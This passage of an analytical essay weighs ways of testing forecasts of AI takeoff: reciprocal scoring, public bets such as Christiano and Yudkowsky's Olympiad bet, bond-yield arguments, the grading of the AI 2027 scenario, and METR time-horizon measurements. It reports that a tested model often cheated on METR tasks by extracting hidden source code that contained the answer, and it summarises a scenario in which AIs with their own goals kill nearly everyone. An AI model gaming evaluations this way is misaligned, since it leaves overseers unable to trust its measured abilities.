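If the other group consisted of AI experts instead, reciprocal scoring would reward her for saying 12%, so the choice of group largely determines which answer it rewards.

The most serious objection to these methods is that people who share a mistake can reward each other for it. On the tournament's question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the superforecasters' median forecast gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-level result by July 2025. Reciprocal scoring against that median would have given a forecast of 2% a penalty of almost zero and a forecast of 50% a penalty of 0.23. When AI succeeded, the Brier penalties were 0.96 and 0.25 respectively, so reciprocal scoring would have ranked the two forecasts in the wrong order.

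An ordinary survey would have had the same wrong median, and no method can detect a mistake that everyone makes until some evidence arrives. But an unpaid survey would at least have recorded the person who said 50%, while paying people to agree gives her a reason to say 2% instead. On a panel like LEAP, reciprocal scoring could hide much of the experts' disagreement. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking separately for each person's own belief and their prediction of the median, and paying only for the prediction. But then people have no financial incentive to put effort into their own forecasts, which was the original problem.

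Karger and colleagues mention a variant that suits a divided field better. Researchers studying forecasts about China identified four schools of thought and proposed rewarding people for predicting what each school would say. In a version for AI risk, participants would predict the sceptics' median and the concerned group's median separately. Someone who predicted 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group, the medians in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, would get full marks whatever her own view of the risk.

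## Public bets and market prices

A bet on a public event can reward someone who disagrees with everyone else, because the event decides who wins. But the event has to happen while the winner can still benefit, and Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding one they disagreed about.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff online with Ajeya Cotra. In the transcript, Christiano keeps asking for a prediction that they could check before the end of the world. Cotra asked how long AI might take to go from below human ability to far above it, on a range from two hours to two years. By her summary, Christiano ruled out two hours and thought two years likely, while Yudkowsky ruled out nothing. Nobody could settle this disagreement about takeoff speed until takeoff was under way.

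Yudkowsky also named events he thought more likely under Christiano's view than his own. They included programmers of a specified, ordinary skill level earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one AI, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect those salaries, and he didn't expect that much spending until after the main danger. He was willing to bet on growth, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the end of the world was too close for four more years of progress. The bet would have needed an arbitrary trigger, such as 50% growth in one year after less than 10% the year before.

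In November, after a search that lasted three months according to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano and Yudkowsky found that they disagreed about how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025. The IMO gives school students six problems over two days, and about 8% of contestants win gold. Christiano first put the chance for AI below 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at old papers and seeing that four correct answers are sometimes enough. Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

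In February 2022, Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and took Yudkowsky's probability as exactly 16%. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The stake was "epistemic credit". Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem (usually problem 6, by his definition) in any of those years.

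In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that its AI had solved the first five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Google's system had scored 28 the year before, taking more time than the contest allows.

Google DeepMind's result was better verified than OpenAI's. The contest's own graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, so the company's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), could call the result official. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that students who might not reliably win bronze can win gold if the format changes slightly, for example if they have days instead of hours, or can pool their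 ideas and submit only the best solution. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance.

This is a good reason not to rank the two companies' systems against each other, but it did not change the outcome of the bet. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged success. Traders had argued about whether a newer AI could qualify by solving the 2024 paper, until Christiano ruled that only an AI built before the 2025 contest would count. According to a reader's comment under Christiano's original post, the market resolved "yes" and Christiano confirmed it.

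A real-money market on the same event shows how much the resolution rule matters. A win counted only if one of two named prize organisations demonstrated it. In *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a log of the market's trades, "yes" last sold for a tenth of a cent, so traders apparently expected the July results not to count.

### What the result says about takeoff

The likelihood ratio is 0.16 / 0.08, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. An onlooker who gave the two men even odds beforehand would end at 67% for Yudkowsky. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour.

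Even 2 to 1 may be too generous for an onlooker comparing their theories. Christiano said the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. One reader's forecast of 30%, based on intuition alone, beat Yudkowsky's by nearly as much as Yudkowsky's beat Christiano's. A forecaster could therefore do well on this question without a theory of takeoff.

Christiano had also written down how he would react. A gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Since he gave gold only an 8% chance, his forecast of a hard takeoff without it should have been

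(0.30 − 0.08 × 0.50) / 0.92 = 28.3%.

By the Forecasting Research Institute's measure, the question's value to him was about 1.3% of the maximum, similar to that of the better near-term questions in the institute's own studies. The question resolved to the unlikely answer.

He had promised to change his mind less if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He also listed things that a gold medal would not test. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a jump there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields that attract a lot of money.

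By 2025 that description no longer fitted. OpenAI credited its gold result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and longer thinking time, using a language model it had not built for the contest. The result is good evidence that AI's mathematical ability grew faster than Christiano expected. It is much weaker evidence for a hard takeoff, because an AI had already reached silver a year earlier and gold came from the most heavily funded kind of AI research. After the result, one reader of Christiano's post admitted losing track of what the two men's underlying models were.

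### Betting on the end of the world

Yudkowsky could win credit for a forecast about mathematics, but he can't collect on a forecast of extinction once it comes true. Caplan (2017), an economist who considered Yudkowsky's fear of AI fanciful, therefore paid him $100 in January 2017, which Yudkowsky could spend before the world ended if he was right. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

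This makes the bet a loan that extinction would cancel. Doubling the money in 13 years requires an annual interest rate of 2^(1/13) − 1, or 5.5%. Because the repayment rises with prices, this is a real (after-inflation) rate.

The terms look like even odds, but the probability they imply depends on what else the two men could do with the money. Suppose they could both borrow or invest at a real rate *i*. By 2030 the $100 is worth 100(1 + *i*)^13, and Yudkowsky expects to repay 200(1 − *p*), where *p* is his probability of extinction by then. He gains if

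*p* > 1 − (1 + *i*)^13 / 2,

and Caplan gains if his own probability is below the same threshold.

| Real interest rate available elsewhere | Probability of extinction at which the bet breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Someone who would otherwise pay more than 5.5% above inflation for a personal loan could profit from these terms without fearing AI. Caplan has to trust a borrower who may see little reason to save for the repayment. At $100, a public reputation for being willing to bet is probably worth more to either man than the money. The bet therefore shows that they disagree, but it doesn't reveal either man's probability.

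Greg Colbourn later accepted the same terms, receiving $250 from Caplan in return for $500 in 2030. Because he had less time before the same deadline, he pays a higher rate. Doubling the money over seven years, for example, would cost 10.4% a year. Colbourn also took €10,000 in a similar bet that runs to the end of 2027. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* reports that Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and would bring doom with about 90% probability, while his opponent put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. When beliefs are that far apart, almost any terms look good to both sides, so the terms reveal little about what either believes.

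### A $300,000 bet on growth

If explosive growth happens, people who bet on it would be alive to collect. Five people made a bet about it in August 2026, which is still open. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen together put up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old.

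The terms deal with several of the problems that make forecasts hard to settle:

- Measuring from the previous peak excludes a rebound from a deep recession.
- Only humans count as people, even if official statistics some day include AI systems in the population.
- If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the government's third estimate for that quarter decides.
- Later revisions of the data cannot reopen the bet.
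- If the government stops publishing the series, a neutral arbiter decides.

At odds of 4 to 1, the break-even probability is 20%. Nobody pays in advance, so the bettors can keep their money invested until the bet settles, and the interest rate matters much less than in Caplan's bets. But the winners have to trust the losers to pay.

The value of money after explosive growth also affects the odds. Let *v* be the value to the winner of a dollar in that world, relative to a dollar in an ordinary one. Someone who stakes $1 to win $4 breaks even if the probability of explosive growth is 1/(1 + 4*v*). If everyone is so rich that *v* is 0.5, that probability is 33%. MacAskill's case could be different, because his winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, and he might value such donations more in that world.

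The agreement doesn't give each side's probability, so an onlooker can't learn much from the result. If the two sides believed 40% and 5%, success would favour the growth optimists by 8 to 1, and failure would favour their opponents by about 1.6 to 1. If they believed 25% and 15%, the ratios would be only 1.7 to 1 and 1.1 to 1.

The bet tests whether AI will transform measured output by 2033, not how abruptly. A slow takeoff by Christiano's test, with growth of about 19% a year, would pass the 15% threshold, and so would a fast one. If growth doesn't reach 15% by 2033, the result would also be ambiguous, because Yudkowsky would have to take Moll's side of the bet, and so would Narayanan and Kapoor.

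Official statistics could also miss part of the growth. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes his 20-year bet on world output with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period. Caplan has agreed to try to count production that the statistics leave out, such as machines that autonomous AIs build in space. Counting this production fits the purpose of the bet better than using an official series alone, but Karnofsky must trust his opponent's judgment.

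### Prices on distant questions

Markets combine the bets of many people, but on distant questions they have the same problem with interest as Caplan's loan. Soon after the Manifold market on the Olympiad opened, one trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40% and complained that the bet would tie up the money for years. Suppose a market will pay $1 in ten years if some event happens, and traders must deposit the full amount they could lose. If they can earn 5% a year elsewhere, betting against an impossible event is more profitable only if its price is above 39 cents. A price of 30% could therefore persist even if every well-informed trader knew the event was impossible.

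The price can also move a long way shortly before a question resolves. The Olympiad market reached 85% at one point, but *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* showed 45% shortly before the 2025 contest. Traders had learned a great deal since 2022, yet they gave the right answer worse odds just before the event than they had earlier.

### The argument from real interest rates

Bond markets are far larger and bonds pay interest, so they avoid some of these problems. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or extinction. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead, and when fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to pay more.

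The standard formula compares the value of consuming a little more today with the value of saving it for later. In a simple version,

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the annual hazard of extinction and *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person. The remaining term, *γ*, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* = 1, someone who is twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

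With *ρ* = 1%, *γ* = 1, growth of 2% and no extinction hazard, the interest rate is 3%. It would rise to 11% if investors came to expect growth of 10%, or if they still expected growth of 2% but also expected an 8% annual hazard of extinction. The rate alone can't show which they expect, so it tests beliefs about timing much better than beliefs about risk.

The same is true if investors are unsure. Suppose they see a 20% chance that AI will have killed everyone within ten years. A bond that pays out in ten years is then worth 80% of its usual price, which adds −ln(0.8)/10, or 2.2 percentage points, to its annual interest rate. If they instead see a 20% chance that AI will have made everyone ten times as rich as they would otherwise be, then with *γ* = 1 the bond is worth 0.8 + 0.2/10, or 82% of its usual price, and the rate rises by 2.0 points. The difference of 0.2 points would be too small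 to distinguish from the effects of other things that move interest rates.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish supported the formula with evidence that countries where people expect faster growth tend to have higher real rates. Because long-term rates were low, they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years.

The weakest step is inferring what investors believe from low rates. Few bond traders may have thought about AI in these terms, and those who have may find it hard to profit. They could borrow heavily at long-term rates or bet on bond prices falling, but if they are right, much of the reward will arrive when money is worth little to them or when they are dead. They can do better only if other investors come to agree well before AI arrives. That could take years, and they would have to cover any losses in the meantime.

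The formula also assumes that everyone shares equally in growth. If AI enriches the owners of a few companies and takes other people's jobs, many workers would have reason to save more now, which would lower interest rates. Uncertainty about future income has a similar effect. Companies that borrow to build data centres push rates up, even if nobody expects a takeoff. A high rate would therefore be poor evidence that investors expect transformative AI, and a low rate doesn't rule out that they do.

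### Bond yields after model releases

Studying sudden changes in interest rates can exclude some of the slower influences on them. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect transformative AI sooner.

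According to the formula, investors had either lowered their growth forecasts or become less worried or less hopeful about extreme outcomes. But yields respond to the difference between a release and what investors expected. A model that impressed everyone else could disappoint someone who already expected an early takeoff, and yields would then fall even though that person's timeline was still short.

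Other news could also have affected the result, because the study covers only a small set of dates. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, when frightened investors were buying government bonds. The bank failure can't explain the whole result, since the median response was negative as well as the mean. The study is still fairly good evidence that these releases did not lead bond investors to expect a takeoff, though it covers none of the releases since 2024.

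Share prices might help to distinguish expected growth from extinction risk. In the same simple model with *γ* = 1, shares in the whole economy are worth 1/(*ρ* + *δ*) times their yearly dividends. An extra percentage point of growth and an extra point of extinction hazard both raise the interest rate by one point. But with *ρ* = 1%, the growth leaves shares at 100 times dividends, while the hazard cuts them to 50 times. Rising interest rates would therefore point to growth if share prices kept pace with dividends, and to extinction risk if they fell sharply relative to dividends. However, the test depends on *γ*, about which economists disagree. If *γ* is 2, expecting faster growth also lowers share prices relative to dividends, so a fall could reflect either growth or extinction risk.

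## Scenarios graded against events

A written scenario sets out beliefs as dated events, which readers can check one at a time. A bond yield combines many beliefs in one number, so it is hard to tell which one has changed.

The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues, April 2025), on which Greenblatt based his timetable for Anthropic. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field. During 2025 and 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) gradually improve, especially at programming. Early in 2027, China steals OpenBrain's model, which intensifies its race with the United States. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027. Its AI then speeds up its own development and, within about a year, is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The scenario has two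 endings. In one, both countries keep racing, and AIs with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and its AIs turn out to be safe.

### How the authors measure the pace

Kokotajlo and Lifland write a detailed path, wait, and check whether events are roughly following it. If they are, they estimate how fast, and shift the rest of the path to match. Their estimate is a pace multiplier, *m*:

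*m* = (time the scenario takes to reach today's value) / (time it really took).

If a company's revenue after nine months equals the scenario's figure for month six, *m* is 6/9, or 67%. Any later event then moves to

start + (scenario date − start) / *m*.

In the scenario, an Automated Coder (a slightly weaker milestone than a superhuman coder) arrives around the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the predicted pace, it would take 1.75 / 0.75 = 2.33 years and arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

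The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) is the first full grading and covers events up to the end of 2025.

| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
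| Speed-up of AI software research | Rising from an early-2025 estimate | By late 2025, about where the scenario started |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The averages they display run from 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They rejected those figures because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, while their main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. They averaged by category instead, which is reasonable and makes their scenario look less accurate. If the seven compute predictions averaged 90%, for example, the other eight would have to average only about 62% to produce the mean of 75%.

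At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. When they included that slowdown in their newer model, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### The choice of yardstick

METR's time horizon shows how much a grade can depend on what counts as the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the measured 80% horizon with a central path from their April 2025 model, taken from the paths that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as on that path. Compared with the path on the graph they had originally shared, which contained an error, the same measurement gave 0.66. Applying the formula above to these figures gives an Automated Coder in December 2026 and November 2027, respectively.

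The central path also becomes very steep, reaching an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. A different path, which the group drew by hand for its newer model, reaches a horizon of about a year. Todd had forecast 6 hours and thought in October that he was on track.

If AI's horizon were 6 hours in December 2026, it would be a twentieth of the central path's 120 hours, but the pace multiplier would make the miss look modest. Suppose the path passes 3 hours in April 2026, about when AI did. To reach 120 hours by December, the horizon on the path must double more than five times in eight months, so it would pass 6 hours by about June. Counting from April 2025, the scenario would have taken 14 months to reach 6 hours and AI would have taken 20, for a pace of 70%.

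The SWE-bench result is similarly open to argument. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, credits Anthropic's Opus 4.1 with 80% in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 with 82% in September, and calls the prediction remarkably close. The higher scores probably come from letting the model make several attempts and choosing the best. By the summer, AI had made 2.5 of the predicted 13 points of progress by the group's count and 8 by the outside count. OpenAI has since said the benchmark is no longer a good measure, partly because some of its tests are faulty.

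The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work, was the most important part of the forecast, and pointed out that its pace was only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had risen about as fast as he had expected, but from a lower starting point. His group had since concluded that AI was less useful in early 2025 than they had assumed. If a scenario starts at an uplift of 1.3 and the true figure rises from 1.1 to 1.3 during the first year, the formula gives a pace of zero, because the true figure has only reached the scenario's starting point, even though AI became much more useful. The 17% therefore understates recent progress, but it does show that AI was further from automating research than the scenario claimed.

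### The August 2026 revision

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario at 70–90%, depending on the measures and averaging method, and used 75% for its own forecasts.

Taken literally, a rise from 65% to 75% means that progress was much faster in 2026 than in 2025. At 65%, the first nine months brought 5.9 months of the scenario's progress. At 75%, the total by mid-August was 12.4 months, so the last seven and a half months brought 6.5, a pace of 87%. But some of the increase could come from changes in what the group graded. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 compute predictions. It also began to estimate uplift separately for public and internal AI systems.

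Revenue growth has clearly sped up. The scenario projected annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's at about $65 billion by then. Lifland says valuations had also caught up with the scenario by the spring, when the leading companies were close to the $1 trillion it projected for April. One reader of the group's August update objected that competition can hold revenue down however capable AI becomes, and another objected that revenue can rise without any gain in capability. Revenue is easier to check than uplift, but it is weaker evidence of how close AI is to doing research alone.

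The August grading also lists several misses. The largest was public attention to AI, which had not increased in the survey that the scenario used. China had not merged its AI projects or given computing power the priority that the scenario describes under the heading "China Wakes Up". The scenario describes OpenBrain as protected against criminal hackers and insiders, but the group did not think Anthropic or OpenAI had earned that rating, because neither was secure against its own AI agents. The scenario came closer on the best Chinese models, which it put about six months behind. One analysis found a gap of about seven months.

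The AI Futures Project had published no newer grading by early October.

### What the grades leave out

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and readers found places where they were lenient. One noted that they had judged the predictions about Agent-1, OpenBrain's late-2025 model, mostly correct, although on the group's own graph Agent-1 seemed to need an 80% horizon of between a week and a month, which no real model had. Another objected to the verdict that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was "on track". That verdict relied on OpenAI and Anthropic having tightened their safeguards, but Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the danger. A third pointed out that companies now release their best models within about a month, while the scenario seemed to imply several months of secret use. One author agreed and said he had forgotten to mention this. The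 omission matters for takeoff because secret progress inside OpenBrain is a large part of the scenario.

Some of the predictions were also easy. The scenario describes companies training models to follow a written specification, which Lifland and Kokotajlo admit was already true when they published it. Others are hard to grade. In the scenario, extreme incidents like those of 2023 and 2024 no longer occur, but in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had excluded incidents that users provoke, and this one was partly provoked. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the grading added that nobody can check a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

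The broad picture of agents has held up better. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) agrees that agents have disappointed consumers but made great progress in coding and research. Its example of a disappointment is OpenAI's checkout tool, which produced poor results in a trial with Walmart.

Self-grading can be stricter than this. The State of AI Report (2026) makes about ten predictions a year, each with an event and a deadline, and never edits the wording afterwards. It scored its 2025 predictions as 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses, and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. The success rate is 20% if they count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is an outsider's grading of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one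 as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. As a further precaution, it states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

### A path that may not continue

The bigger problem is that the multiplier assumes the scenario's path is right and only its timing is wrong. One reader of Second Thoughts described AI 2027 as two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and another in which it suddenly takes over most white-collar work. Events can closely follow the first story without making the second any more likely than it would be under a rival forecast.

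Slowing the scenario to 65% of its original pace also lengthens its takeoff from one year to about a year and a half, although nobody measured anything about takeoff in 2025. Kokotajlo's own median for takeoff was still about one year.

A pace below 100% also doesn't mean that the authors' forecasts were too fast. They chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time they published. In AXRP's *50*, an August 2026 podcast interview, Lifland explains that changing the dates would have meant a lot of rewriting. His own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, about five years away, while the scenario takes just under two. If events had followed his median at a steady pace, they would have scored about 40%. A grade of 65% therefore means that events moved faster than he had expected, if the rest of the path can be trusted.

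Lifland also defends the scenario's more unlikely details. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event. The chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or 52%, but a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one. A realistic scenario therefore has to contain surprises, most of which will be the wrong ones. Lifland remembers thinking there was only about a 10–20% chance that AIs would develop the particular goals they have in the scenario. His argument is a good reason not to count every wrong detail against the scenario, but it also makes the scenario harder to refute.

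Kokotajlo treats the grading as a separate line of evidence. In August, his group's forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. He noted that the 75% pace also pointed to a similar date, and moved his forecast one month earlier because of it. But the grading also measures uplift, revenue and time horizons, among other things, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The same people also chose all the inputs, and they concede they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

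In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether takeoff would begin in 2027. Lifland rejected Second Thoughts' stronger claim that rival views predict the same things until strong AGI exists. He expects plenty of evidence before then, but worries that none of it will be obvious enough to change people's minds.

### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

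Kokotajlo had some reason to trust the method. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of the next five years. Scott Alexander reviewed it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* and thought it read like a slightly garbled history of what had happened since. Alexander was not a neutral judge, because he helped write AI 2027.

Alexander lists three errors in Kokotajlo's predictions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda, which had not appeared. Counting from mid-2021, the export controls came more than twice as fast as he expected, and the Diplomacy result at least two and a half times as fast. The propaganda's pace was about zero,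 so no single multiplier could have corrected all three predictions.

The success also comes from one scenario that people remember because it did well. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review, found that most of the predictions it collected about 2025 were too optimistic about AI. It notes that people who make striking short-range forecasts are more likely to expect fast progress. This is compatible with Todd's finding that superforecasters and expert panels underestimated the pace of AI progress, because the two reviews cover different people.

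### A sceptic's forecast for 2027

No rival forecaster has made predictions on the full list of quantities used to grade AI 2027, but a separate survey covers two of them. Its respondents, like AI 2027, overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score for the end of 2025, expecting 88% when the true figure was 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, a larger error than AI 2027's.

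In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) expects large language models to plateau because they are good at recall and step-by-step reasoning but bad at what he calls deep thinking, the unconscious search for new connections that produces jokes and scientific ideas. Lunt, a programmer who thought AI improved his productivity by less than 25%, published his predictions so that he could not later claim to have been right without having committed himself beforehand.

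| Question | AI 2027 | Lunt | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can developers make a 2025-quality video game in a month by July 2027? | Yes | No | Open |
| Does AI outperform most coders and AI researchers by the end of 2027? | Yes | No | Open; a 75% pace gives an Automated Coder in mid-2027 |
| Do models still reason in text at the end of 2027? | No, they switch in March 2027 | Yes | Not yet due |
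| Do Chinese spies steal a leading model by the end of 2027? | Yes, early in the year | No | Not yet due |
| Does a committee with real power consider slowing AI down by the end of 2027? | Yes | No | Not yet due |
| Do people broadly accept by the end of 2027 that language models are plateauing? | No | Yes | Against Lunt so far |
| Does AI make important scientific breakthroughs by the end of 2027, other than by accident? | Yes | No | Against Lunt, if mathematics counts |

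The last two rows are the most informative so far. Lunt could dismiss AI's rapid gains on FrontierMath, since he argues that models pass hard exams because they have seen millions of similar problems. He would find it harder to explain solutions to previously unsolved problems. OpenAI claims hundreds of other results besides its Millennium Prize proof, though mathematicians have yet to check much of this work. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem or something similar.

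But this does not show that AI 2027 was right and Lunt was wrong. In a 2025 reply, Lifland agreed with most of Lunt's list as a median forecast, including, it seems, the item on scientific breakthroughs. AI 2027 was roughly his 80th percentile for speed, so he thought there was about a four-in-five chance that progress would be slower. Kokotajlo also replied that everyone on the team expected timelines longer than 2027, and asked Lunt for his own median. Lunt gave 2050 for a superhuman coder and called the date essentially worthless.

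Lunt imagined himself gloating at Christmas 2027, but how much credit he would deserve depends on the forecasts behind the scenario. According to a reader who compared Kokotajlo's published forecasts, Kokotajlo gave a 23% chance in August 2026 that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. If Lunt's confidence amounts to giving this a 1% chance, the result would favour Kokotajlo by 23 to 1 if it happens, and Lunt by only 1.3 to 1 (0.99 / 0.77) if it doesn't.

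Matthew Barnett, whose forecast appears in *2025 in AI predictions*, disagrees with AI 2027 only about later events and expects the scenario to look roughly correct until around 2029. He does not expect US economic growth to exceed 15% in any year up to then, or labour force participation to fall by more than half. In Alexander's summary of the scenario, by contrast, AI automates most of the economy by about 2029. Good grades for AI 2027 in 2026 and 2027 would therefore count in Barnett's favour too.

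## Measured AI progress as a test of speed

The grades for AI 2027 depend on measurements of time horizons, research speed-ups and revenue. Forecasters can also use these measurements directly to check whether AI is improving at a steady rate or an increasing one. The rate should keep increasing if AI is speeding up its own development. A single change, such as the wider use of reinforcement learning, should instead make the rate jump once and then hold steady or fall back.

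### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each of its tasks. Then, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve to each AI's results. This S-shaped curve gives the AI's chance of success on a task of any length. One way to write it is

P(success) / P(failure) = (*h*/*t*)^*β*,

where *t* is the time a person needs and *β* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, success and failure are equally likely, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Suppose *h* is 5 hours and *β* is 1. The AI then has an 80% chance on a task that takes a person 75 minutes and a 20% chance on one that takes 20 hours.

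METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The top of that interval is two doublings above the bottom, or about eight months of progress at the recent pace. Long tasks are the main weakness of the measurement. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more, and METR timed people on 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest.

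| Models released since | Doubling time, old set of 170 tasks | Doubling time, new set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using old results for the earliest models) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later. Continuous acceleration could explain this, but a single change of pace around 2024 would produce the same pattern, because an earlier starting date includes more of the slow years. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Switching to the new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

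The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven scale for AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, each doubling in length made tasks harder by a similar amount. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. AI time horizons passed through the easier range between GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, which probably exaggerates the growth since 2024. The uneven scale can't explain all of that growth, because the horizon still doubled about every 3.7 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, both well above 30 minutes.

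The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, shifting the whole curve up or down without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong, however, if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. METR would then have underestimated how long those tasks would take an ordinary expert, and true growth would be faster than it looks. Nobody outside METR has the data to test for this bias.

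### The ceiling on long tasks

By the summer of 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends on how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
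|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

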